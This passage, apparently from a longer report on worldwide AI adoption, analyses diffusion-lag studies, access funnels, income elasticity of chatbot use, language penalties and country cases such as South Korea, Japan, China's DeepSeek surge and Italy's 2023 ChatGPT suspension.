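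Kenny and Yang's finding is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's. Kenny and Yang follow one technology through time, and a country that got it late will catch up for decades even if its intensity never improves, like the late adopter in the invented example. Comin and Mestieri remove that effect and compare older technologies with newer ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) also found that countries converge within a typical technology, at about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years.

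### Technologies since 1990

The newest of the 25 technologies Comin and Mestieri studied is the internet, which they date to 1983. Fink and colleagues applied the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar power, wind power, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. They found an average adoption lag of 41 years.

They state in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their own estimates, which include only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years. The average for all technologies invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably describes that longer period.

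Some recent technologies spread slowly. The average lag was 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. These lags are long partly because the researchers date solar power from a silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, decades before either was cheap enough to compete.

They also report that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, but this average includes the advanced economies, which are at 100% by definition. Without them, the average is about 43%.

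The most hopeful result is for mobile networks, where intensity in developing economies was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Relative intensity in developing economies fell by about 0.3% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and rose by 1.2% with each later year for those invented since. Fink and colleagues see this as evidence that developing countries skipped landlines in favor of mobile phones, and that digital technologies may narrow old gaps.

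The evidence for a turning point is thin. It rests on three inventions, all mobile networks, and the later ones could often use masts and licenses already in place. The method gave usable estimates for only 98 of the 251 country-technology pairs for these networks, 15 of them from advanced economies. Lags for these networks fell faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. However, the researchers warn against relying on so few observations.

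The network data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who have no phone. An operator can cover a whole city with a few hundred masts, whether or not its residents can afford a data plan. Where the data count devices or users instead, the averages are similar to those for older inventions, at 50% for personal computers, 44% for the internet and 43% for mobile phones, with advanced economies included. But CHAT's data on these three technologies end in 2003, before mobile phones became common in most poor countries.

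### How far the pattern applies to AI

The late arrival of new technologies caused much of the difference between countries in the nineteenth century, but it hardly matters for chatbots. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at its launch, about 25% a month later, and close to 20% after that. No earlier technology in their data spread abroad nearly as fast. Differences in use among countries where AI companies offer their products must therefore have causes other than late arrival.

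The delay may be longer for the versions people use than for a technology's first arrival. In Comin and Mestieri's model, D is the age of the best version in use in a country, so it can stay above zero long after the first version arrives. If people in poorer countries mostly use free chatbots that run on older models, while firms in rich countries pay for the newest ones, D for AI would be small but above zero. AI companies release models so often that even a lag of several months could mean a large difference in what the tools can do.

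The average lags in these studies are a poor guide to AI because lags vary more by technology than by country. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28%. AI's lag also depends on the date chosen for its invention. It is nearly seventy years if AI dates from the first research programs of the 1950s, and almost zero if it dates from ChatGPT.

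Gaps in how intensively countries use a technology seem more likely to carry over to AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its 20% share of ChatGPT's traffic is roughly five times the world average per person, although the lack of official access in China accounts for part of this. Microsoft's figures put AI use in the Global South at 56% of the level in the North, which is close to the historical 53% only by coincidence. Microsoft measures adoption, while the 53% describes how much countries use a technology after accounting for when it arrived and how rich they are. A gap in messages or spending per person would probably be much larger than Microsoft's gap in users.

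Countries' relative positions have also persisted. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that a country that ranked high in the use of one technology usually ranked high in others. According to Comin and Mestieri's survey, among 15 rich countries, those that had used an older technology heavily tended to adopt its successor more. This counts against the idea that old equipment holds leaders back. AI only partly fits the pattern. Singapore and Norway rank high, as they do for most digital technologies, but the United States, the usual benchmark in these studies, was 21st in Microsoft's ranking in early 2026.

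Economists can't yet settle the question by fitting the equation to AI. The method estimates a technology's arrival date and intensity of use from the way growth slows, but AI models are improving so quickly that use per person may still be speeding up. When use is accelerating, the method would give a meaningless arrival date, as it did for some African countries after their civil wars.

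## Income, electricity, internet access and skills

To use a chatbot, a person needs electricity, an internet connection and enough skill to work a phone or computer. Misra and colleagues describe these needs as a funnel, because some people drop out at each step. More people drop out in poor countries, but those who get through every step still differ in whether they use AI.

### The access funnel

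According to Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026, 98.1% of people in the Global North have electricity, 90.1% use the internet, 70.1% have basic digital skills and 27.5% use generative AI. In the Global South, the figures are 88.9%, 65.7%, 48.2% and 15.4%. Within each region, dividing a figure by the one before it gives the share of people at one step who reach the next.

| Step | North | South | North ÷ South | Share of the gap |
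|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | 17% |
| Are online, among those with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 | 37% |
| Have digital skills, among those online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 | 10% |
| Use AI, among those with digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 | 35% |
| Use AI, among everyone | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 | 100% |

The four ratios multiply to 1.79, the overall gap. The last column uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, so the internet step accounts for ln 1.24 / ln 1.79, or 37%, of the gap.

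Electricity and internet access together account for a little over half of the gap. If the South had the North's rates of both, and the rates at the later steps stayed the same, AI use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online. Most of the remaining gap arises at the last step, which covers all other possible factors, including price, language and the kind of work people do. With the second-quarter figures from 凤凰网, the rates at that step become 41% in the North and 34% in the South, and the ratio between them stays nearly the same.

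The skills figures, 70.1% and 48.2%, may be shares of internet users. Microsoft presents them as shares of the whole population, but its source is a set of statistics on internet users from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. If they are shares of internet users, the skills step accounts for about 65% of the gap, and among people with digital skills, Southerners are slightly more likely than Northerners to use AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI. That is closer to the number of people without digital skills if the figures are shares of the population (about 3.9 billion) than if they are shares of internet users (about 5 billion). But Microsoft may have counted the four billion in some other way.

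### People who are already online

To estimate AI use among people online, Misra and colleagues divided each country's AI User Share by the share of its people who use the internet. In the 15 least-connected of the 111 economies with enough data for their own estimate, an average of 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people online, the average was 23% in those 15 economies and 20% in the others. The adjustment raised Zambia's figure from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%, both above the 28% for Americans who are online.

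They conclude that demand already exists in these countries and that the main obstacle is access. As further evidence, they cite unusually frequent Google searches for ChatGPT in Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Peru. Sri Lanka fits this conclusion poorly, because only 12% of people online there use AI.

Some of the apparent demand reflects who is online. About 29% of Pakistanis use the internet, and they are probably younger, richer and better educated than the rest. In Norway nearly everyone is online, including people with little interest in computers. The comparison is therefore between a select group of Pakistanis and almost all Norwegians. Misra and colleagues accept that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly.

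The calculation may also inflate the figures for poorly connected countries, because dividing by a small internet share magnifies any error from the minimum device factor.

The choice of comparison group matters too. The "other economies" include many middle-income countries with modest AI use, and each country counts equally regardless of size. In the funnel, which covers the whole North and South, about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with about 23% in the South. Many people in poor countries clearly take up AI once they can, but better connections alone would not close this gap. A study that followed people as they first came online would be a better test of unmet demand.

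### How AI use rises with income

Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the AI User Share. A rank correlation compares the order of countries on two lists, and is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.83 means that richer countries usually have higher AI use, but it doesn't measure how much higher.

Countries with almost the same income can still differ a great deal.

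| Country | GDP per person | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | $33,509 | 39.7% |
| South Korea | $33,121 | 25.9% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 17.7% |
| Japan | $33,767 | 16.7% |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 25.4% |
| Vietnam | $4,282 | 21.2% |
| Indonesia | $4,876 | 11.7% |

AI use is higher in Jordan than in Japan, which is more than seven times as rich. AI use also rises more slowly with income among rich countries. Apart from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, most rich countries have rates between 25% and 45%, and the United States and Denmark are below the level their incomes would predict.

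In September 2025, Anthropic reported that countries with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% higher Claude use per working-age person, an income elasticity of about 0.7. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis on data from November 2025 and again found 0.7. The agreement shows that the estimate is stable but does not independently confirm it, because both analyses cover the same company's customers, only three months apart.

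With a constant elasticity of 0.7, use is proportional to income raised to the power 0.7. Belgium's GDP per person, about $54,700, is almost exactly twice Portugal's. Since 2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62, Belgians would use Claude 62% more per person than the Portuguese. A country ten times as rich as another would use it about five times as much per person. Because use rises less than proportionally with income, Belgium would use about 19% less Claude per dollar of GDP than Portugal. These are average differences between countries at one time, so Portugal's use would not necessarily rise by 62% if its income doubled.

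The income elasticity of Claude use is probably much higher than that of AI adoption in general. Norway is about 35 times as rich as India, so an elasticity of 0.7 predicts 12 times as much Claude use per person. In Misra and colleagues' figures, Norway's AI User Share is only 3.2 times India's. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's index includes how much people use Claude, which has no upper limit. Another may be that people in rich countries are more likely to choose Claude over other AI tools.

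### Does the relation hold within income groups?

According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, GDP per person explains differences in AI adoption between countries well. Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project disputes this in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026). Strauss split the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into three equal groups by income and estimated the elasticity of adoption with respect to GDP per person separately in each.

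| Group | Countries | Elasticity | Extra use that goes with twice the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 38 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Middle income | 38 | 0.44 | 36% |
| High income | 38 | 0.63 | 55% |
| All | 114 | 0.69 | 61% |

Strauss presents the same analysis in the essay *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), writing that the relation between income and Claude use weakens in all three groups. It largely disappears among middle-income countries, where income explains only about 17% of the variation in Claude use. Strauss concludes that these countries can raise AI use through education, infrastructure and language access without first becoming richer.

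Explained variation drops partly because the sample is split. GDP per working-age person in the middle group ranges from $9,273 in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland, a ratio of about four, whereas in the full sample the richest countries are many times richer than the poorest. A narrower range of incomes explains less of the variation in use, even if the underlying relationship is the same.

The elasticity of 0.44 is also imprecise. If income explains 17% of the variation among 37 countries, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. This interval excludes zero but includes 0.7, so the relation among middle-income countries may or may not be weaker than elsewhere. Strauss also tried partial pooling, a method that pulls each group's estimate toward a common value, more strongly when the data give little reason to think the groups differ. Strauss describes the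 pull as very strong, which suggests that the data do not clearly distinguish the three elasticities. Strauss's interval for the elasticity widened from 0.61 to 0.77 to a range of 0.33 to 0.74, so 0.7 should not be treated as precise.

In Microsoft's data, AI use also rises somewhat with income among middle-income countries. Among the economies with their own estimates in Misra and colleagues' table, the average AI User Share is 14.4% for the 17 with a GDP per person between $6,000 and $10,000, and 19.2% for the 20 between $10,000 and $23,000.

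Strauss also faults Anthropic for including the Seychelles, a small island country that scored many times higher than any similar country, probably because people elsewhere were routing their traffic through it. According to its report, Anthropic left the Seychelles out of all its geographic analyses because much of the traffic was abusive. The criticism therefore applies to anyone who uses the published data without removing the country, but it does not undermine the 0.7 elasticity. Strauss found that removing the most unusual countries changes the overall elasticity by only about 5%.

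A lower elasticity among middle-income countries means that income differences within the group go with smaller differences in AI use. It does not establish Strauss's claim that these countries use more AI than their incomes predict. The group also does not contain "much of the world's population", as Strauss says it does, because China is not in the data and India and Indonesia are in the low-income group.

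The critique's other points are stronger. Low use of Claude may only mean that people prefer ChatGPT. The data also come from the consumer version, where 46% of use is for work, compared with 74% among businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface. Microsoft's data, which cover 19 tools, also show a strong correlation with income, so the relation probably isn't limited to Claude, but the elasticity could be quite different for other products.

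### What income stands for

Anthropic cautions that income and education may be proxies for other conditions. Rich countries usually also have good schools, fast internet and many office jobs, so the effects of these factors are hard to separate.

Kuwait is a partial exception. Oil has made it as rich as Spain, and nearly everyone there is online, but its AI use is less than half of Spain's. Income and internet access alone are not enough to produce high use. Oil wealth doesn't prevent it, though, since the United Arab Emirates, another rich Gulf state, has the highest AI use in the world.

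The best evidence on office jobs comes from American states, which share a national government, a main language and the same AI products. Across states, a 1% higher GDP per person goes with 1.8% higher Claude use, a larger difference than between countries. But income explains less of the variation between states than between countries. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explains more than income does, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. A 1% higher share goes with 0.36% higher Claude use. If the same held between countries, part of the relation between income and Claude use would reflect the kinds of jobs people do. However, about a third of conversations with Claude are about computing, so the mix of jobs probably matters more for Claude than for ChatGPT or Gemini.

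The evidence on schooling is weaker. Anthropic measures schooling by the years of education a reader would need to understand users' messages, and countries with higher scores use Claude more. Across American states, this relationship disappears after controlling for GDP and other characteristics. The measure also covers only people who already use Claude, so it is weak evidence on whether a lack of schooling keeps others from starting.

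Prices may affect how intensively people use AI more than whether they use it at all, because most chatbots have a free version. A $20 monthly subscription would cost 18% of GDP per person in Pakistan and 0.3% in the United States. A convincing test of the effect of prices would need a country where the price changed suddenly while everything else stayed the same.

### What people in richer and poorer countries use AI for

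Countries with the same adoption rate may use AI for different things. Anthropic classified a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Work was the most common purpose overall. Schoolwork made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and work and personal use made up larger shares in richer ones.

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied an earlier period and a different product. They sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They included only people with at least five conversations, to leave out those who were just trying the chatbot. An AI model then sorted the conversations by purpose, and its classifications matched a human reviewer's about as often as two human reviewers' matched each other.

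In two-thirds of the countries, schoolwork was the main purpose for most users. Use for schoolwork was less common in countries with higher GDP per person (rank correlation −0.64), while use for leisure was more common (0.69). Household tasks and personal care, such as cooking and health questions, were also more common in richer countries, though they were the main purpose for fewer than 10% of users.

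The two studies have opposite results for paid work. Daepp and Slaughter found it less common in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.38, while Anthropic found it more common. This may be partly because Claude attracts more programmers than Copilot did and Anthropic's sample includes paying customers. Office workers in rich countries may also have had another AI tool at work by 2024 and used the free Copilot mainly at home. The finding about paid work is therefore less certain than those about schoolwork and leisure, which appear in both studies.

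Anthropic suggests several reasons for the pattern. Early adopters of a technology tend to have a specific need for it, such as coding or homework, and casual uses follow as adoption spreads. In September 2025, Anthropic found that coding made up a smaller share of Claude use in richer countries, although it was the most common use in every country. Schoolwork may suit a free account better than large programming projects do, and people in richer countries have more free time and steadier connections.

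Another possible reason is that poorer countries usually have younger populations, so more of their potential users are students. If that explains much of the pattern, schoolwork will make up a smaller share of use as today's students take jobs, even if incomes do not rise.

### What holds back firms and governments

Students can use a chatbot on their own, but a firm or ministry that wants AI to do part of its work also needs what the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls "complements", which include reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages. Developing countries often lack all of these. The report notes that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, but it predicts that AI will raise productivity only slowly where the complements are missing.

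The World Bank's October 2026 article *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that disorganized data, weak management and a lack of digital skills among staff now hold back firms and governments more than access to the technology, since cloud services have made powerful tools cheap and widely available. In South Asia, unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy add to these problems. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-center capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline. Low wages may also slow adoption, because they reduce what a firm saves by automating a task.

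According to the article, about 23% of India's formal firms report using AI in some way, compared with 43% in the United States. The gap is wider for advanced uses. Overall use differs by less than a factor of two, which is small for countries whose incomes differ by a factor of 33. But the Indian figure leaves out the small shops, farms and family businesses where most Indians work, so AI use across the whole Indian economy is probably much lower.

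The World Bank recommends that most developing countries adapt existing AI to their own needs instead of building frontier models. It argues for "small AI", cheap single-task tools that people can use by text message or voice call on a basic phone. Such tools already help health workers screen patients, farmers plan around the weather and teachers prepare lessons. They can reach people counted as excluded in the funnel, since a farmer can receive a forecast by text message without an internet connection or much digital skill.

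The drawback of small AI is that each tool takes local data and skilled staff to build and maintain. General chatbots need neither, and they keep getting better at the same tasks, so a government may pay for a specialized tool that a free chatbot soon outperforms. The case for small AI is therefore strongest where people have a basic phone but no internet connection. Small AI could also widen the gap between a country's benefits from AI and its measured adoption, because Microsoft's AI User Share would not count farmers who get their forecasts by text message.

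## Language, product availability and government policy

South Korea and Japan have almost the same GDP per person, but in the second quarter of 2026 about 41% of working-age South Koreans used generative AI, compared with 25% of working-age Japanese. Income cannot explain this gap. Microsoft and other researchers have looked for the cause in how well AI models handle a country's language, which products its people can get, and what its government does.

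### Why a model's language skill matters

A chatbot is worth using if it saves more time than the user spends asking, reading and correcting. In an invented example, a usable draft of a letter saves a shop owner 20 minutes, and reading any draft takes 5. If 90% of drafts are usable, the average saving is 13 minutes. At 50% it is 5 minutes, and at 25% it is zero. A modest improvement in the model's command of a language can therefore make a chatbot worth using in that language.

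Languages that models handle poorly also cost more to use. Models split text into short pieces called tokens, and the same sentence takes several times as many tokens in some Asian and African languages as in English. People who write in those languages wait longer for answers and reach free-plan limits sooner.

Anyone who knows English can get around both problems by writing in it. Daepp and Slaughter ran a language-identification program on a sample of Copilot conversations from 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was usually smaller than the share of the population that knows English, but in Africa, Asia and Oceania it was larger. English speakers there tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbors, so it would be hard to separate the effects of language and income even with data on individuals.

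### What multilingual benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test a model's language skill by asking it the same exam questions in several languages. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MMMLU is a translation of it into 14 languages. A lower score in Yoruba than in English suggests that the model is weaker in Yoruba, though translation mistakes can also lower the score. These exams test reading and knowledge, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can write a natural letter in Yoruba.

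Daepp and Slaughter used MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, and averaged the scores of 15 models. The languages of Europe and the Americas averaged 64.6, those of Asia and Oceania 58.1, and the five African languages 41.3. People rarely wrote to Copilot in a language with a score below about 65, and above that level use rose with the score.

The sampling method exaggerates this threshold. It took at most 250 people from each country, so a language spoken mostly in one country could supply only about 0.5% of the 54,841 users, however well the models handled it. Spanish and French speakers could come from dozens of countries. The cap is a weaker explanation for Arabic, which is an official language in more than twenty countries yet appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

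Translation tests measure writing as well as reading. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the average translation score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases for low-resource languages, which have little online text for models to learn from. The score for high-resource languages was already near the top of the scale and rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages, so the remaining disadvantage depends heavily on which model a person uses.

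*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports similar results. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the runner-up scored 64.4. Across all languages, Gemini averaged 86.7, while two versions of a DeepSeek model averaged about 60.

### How large the language penalty is

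*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) gives the only worldwide estimate. It sorts languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by the amount of text online, and assigns each country to the group of its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource group of countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

Most of that difference comes from factors other than language, since the low-resource countries are also poorer and less connected and have younger populations. When the comparison gave more weight to the countries that most resembled the low-resource ones in income, electricity, internet access and age structure, the gap shrank to 2.1 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the low-resource countries' level of use and less than a fifth of the original gap.

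The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave estimates of the gap between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and two of their intervals just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 countries. The penalty is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The true penalty could be larger than estimated because of flaws in the data. Benin counts as a high-resource country because of French, though many people there do not speak French well enough to use a chatbot in it. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also the official language, counts as low-resource. Burkina Faso also counts as low-resource, but it and Benin share one regional average, so the data cannot show any difference between them. Errors like these usually pull an estimate toward zero. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

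If better models quickly brought in new users, the penalty should have shrunk between 2024 and 2025. The estimated change was not significant, but with only one year of data, the penalty could have risen or fallen by a point or more.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI User Share rose by nearly 15 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which covers the first part of that rise, credits better Korean-language models, a viral image feature and government policy.

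AI models have become much better at Korean. On the Korean college entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. According to Microsoft, GPT-4o made everyday tasks such as drafting and translation reliable for Korean speakers for the first time. But the exam questions are public, so some may have been in the later models' training data.

The timing is less convincing. Microsoft dates GPT-4o's release to all users to April 2025, but OpenAI had opened it to free accounts in May 2024. The new feature in spring 2025 was its image generator, which South Koreans used to fill social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. A sudden burst of first-time users fits that release better than a language improvement from the year before.

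People all over the world made Ghibli pictures, though, so the feature alone does not explain why South Korea gained so much more than other countries. Microsoft estimates that AI use grew by more than 80% in South Korea between October 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with 35% worldwide and 25% in the United States. South Korea's growth also continued for a year after the pictures stopped being news. Some of those first-time users probably kept using the tool and showed friends and colleagues what it could do. South Korea may also have been near the steepest part of its diffusion curve, where adoption rises quickly even without a new cause.

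Government policy came too late to have started the rise in South Korea. Microsoft points to measures between July and November 2025, including a National AI Strategy Committee and plans for more AI-focused science high schools. The share of South Koreans using AI grew by 80% between October 2024 and the end of 2025, from about 17% to 30.7%, and roughly nine of those fourteen points came before the measures. Microsoft also lists the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, but it took effect only in January 2026. Policy could have contributed to the growth in 2026, when AI in schools and public services may have reached people who had ignored the Ghibli craze.

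### Japan

Japan's AI User Share rose by 8 points over the same period. Microsoft attributes much of this to AI models getting better at Japanese. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, and GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o still scored six points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored two points higher in Japanese.

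Accuracy on Japanese professional exams also rose from 50.8% to more than 90%. These figures come from several studies of different exams, including those for doctors and radiological technologists, so older and newer models may not have answered the same questions.

Microsoft charts Japan's rising AI adoption alongside five OpenAI releases, from GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to GPT-5.2 in December. Because these releases came about every two months, almost any increase would follow one of them. Microsoft also writes that Japan's adoption grew more than three times as fast as the world's in early 2026, but its own figures show a gain of 3.4 points for Japan and 1.5 for the world, which is a little over twice as fast.

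A comparison with South Korea suggests that language now plays a small part in Japan's lag. By this measure, Japanese was no longer at a disadvantage by August 2025, and Misra and Zamir's study puts Japanese in a higher resource group than Korean. Yet Japan's adoption in mid-2026 was slightly below South Korea's a year earlier. Japan's older population is another possible cause.

Some of Japan's growth also seems to have little to do with the Japanese language. Developers there uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub in early 2026 than a year before, compared with 78% more worldwide. They may give AI tools instructions in Japanese, but the programming languages are the same everywhere.

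Microsoft extends the language explanation to the rest of Asia, home to twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use has grown fastest since mid-2025, citing the improvement in MMMLU scores. Yet only three of the fifteen, South Korea, Japan and El Salvador, mainly use one of the 14 languages in that test. AI use grew by more than 30% in Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Turkey, but the test doesn't include Thai, Mongolian, Lao or Turkish. Several of these countries also started from very low use, so a gain of one or two percentage points is a large percentage increase.

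Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating each model release as a natural experiment, which would be a better test. If a new model improves sharply in Thai but hardly at all in Lao, use should then rise faster among Thai speakers, and a worldwide craze would not easily explain the difference. Comparing language groups within one multilingual country would be better still, because they share a government and the same products.

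### The DeepSeek jump

A new product can change a country's adoption much faster than income or schooling can. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's launch, while the American share stayed at about 25%.

Because the measure leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, anyone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would look like a new user. But the China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency that surveys internet use and counts every brand, also found that the number of people in China using generative AI doubled, from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025. Most of the jump was therefore real, even though the levels in the two sources are far apart.

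DeepSeek's chatbot was free, worked in China without a VPN, and was good at Chinese. Doubao already had all these advantages, so low price and local access cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also had a model that rivaled the best American ones, and it received weeks of intense publicity. Companies such as Tencent and Baidu quickly built the model into their own products, so it reached people who had never looked for a chatbot.

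In the United States, by contrast, DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, but the share of Americans using AI barely changed. Most people who downloaded it probably already used a chatbot. A free product brings in many new users only where people lack a good alternative.

### Countries that American companies do not serve

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, because of sanctions, local law or their own policies. Many people in these countries use DeepSeek instead. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia.

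If restrictions reduce AI use, restricted countries should have lower rates of use than unrestricted countries with similar incomes. The figures below are from the first half of 2025.

| Country | GDP per person | AI User Share | American chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $13,817 | 7.6% | Restricted |
| Mexico | $13,790 | 16.7% | Available |
| Kazakhstan | $12,919 | 12.7% | Available |
| Belarus | $7,829 | 7.6% | Restricted |
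| Bosnia and Herzegovina | $8,639 | 18.2% | Available |
| Armenia | $8,053 | 6.2% | Available |
| Iran | $4,466 | 9.6% | Restricted |
| Algeria | $5,364 | 11.3% | Available |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 25.4% | Available |

Russia's rate is well below those of both comparison countries, even though Microsoft counts use of the Russian chatbots Alice and GigaChat. Belarus and Iran look less unusual, since Armenia's rate is lower than Belarus's and Algeria's is close to Iran's. Restrictions probably reduce use, but these comparisons don't show by how much, and the data for Russia and Iran are sparse.

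Microsoft estimates that people in Africa also use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek doesn't require a credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships with telecom operators. It may still have few users there, because the market is small. Microsoft does not report how many Africans started using AI because of DeepSeek and how many would otherwise have used a free version of ChatGPT, which may well handle African languages better.

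DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so a company or government can download it and run it on its own servers. No provider can then withdraw that copy, and a later ban on the DeepSeek app would not affect it. The largest version needs expensive hardware, though, so most individuals depend on someone else to host it. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but that matters little in a country without access to the closed ones.

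Governments can also keep out a Chinese product. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's small share in South Korea to strong competitors there. The share may also be small because DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there from February to April 2025, after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and so missed the weeks of greatest publicity.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's restriction was short and sudden, while most last for years and fall on countries that differ from others in many ways. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing its use of that data for training and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy until April 28. Because the order was about privacy and unrelated to how much Italians used AI, economists could treat the block as a natural experiment.

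In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries when Italy blocked ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to tools for getting around internet restrictions. In a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, less experienced Italians produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The productivity results changed so much with the sample that they are weak evidence, and the rise in workarounds is the more reliable finding.

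The episode is also a poor guide to the effect of a lasting ban. Italy blocked one product for four weeks, only months after its launch, when few people relied on it. In early 2025, Italy's AI User Share was 25.8%, close to Germany's 26.5% and Poland's 26.4%. The block had no obvious lasting effect, but nobody knows what Italy's share would have been without it.

### National programs and their targets

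Many governments now want to raise AI use, but few have set a target for it.

| Country | Program | Stated target | AI User Share, first half 2025 to second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI minister and national strategy, 2017 | Abu Dhabi to have the first fully AI-native government by 2027 | 59.4% to 73.3% |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy 2.0, 2023 | 15,000 AI practitioners | 58.6% to 64.3% |
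| South Korea | National AI Strategy Committee, 2025 | A place among the world's top three AI powers | 25.9% to 40.6% |
| China | "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Over 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | 15.4% in the first half of 2025 |

China's target is the only one about adoption, and it is hard to check. The plan covers six areas, including industry, consumption and public services, but it does not define penetration or say whether the percentage refers to people, firms or devices. If it counts devices, a phone maker could raise it by adding an assistant to every new handset, without changing what anyone does. The number of users in China had also doubled before the government published the plan, so a forecaster who credits AI Plus with China's growth would have to show that use grew faster afterwards.

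Microsoft presents the United Arab Emirates as the clearest policy success. The country appointed the world's first minister for AI in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and adopted an AI strategy for nine priority sectors. It also created special visas for AI specialists and "sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Microsoft argues that residents already knew AI from public services when generative AI arrived. The company cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 67% of people in the Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

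The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. High adoption could itself produce trust, since people may come to trust a technology they use every day. Microsoft is also not neutral, having invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in 2024. Nearly nine-tenths of the Emirates' residents are foreigners, most of them of working age, and English is the common language of business. These conditions would probably have raised AI use under any government.

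Singapore raises the same difficulty. Wealth alone doesn't explain its lead, since Qatar is almost as rich but had an AI User Share of 35.7% when Singapore's was 58.6%. But Singapore is a city with no rural population, and most of its people read English. It would be fairer to compare it with Seoul, Shanghai or London, where adoption is probably well above the national average.

A national AI strategy does not guarantee high adoption. Saudi Arabia adopted one in 2020, but in the second half of 2025 its AI User Share was 26.2%, below that of the United States, whose federal government had no comparable program to get the public to use AI. Countries also differ in what they do with their strategies, and those that expect to benefit from AI may be the quickest to write one. Comparing countries with and without a strategy could therefore overstate or understate its effect.

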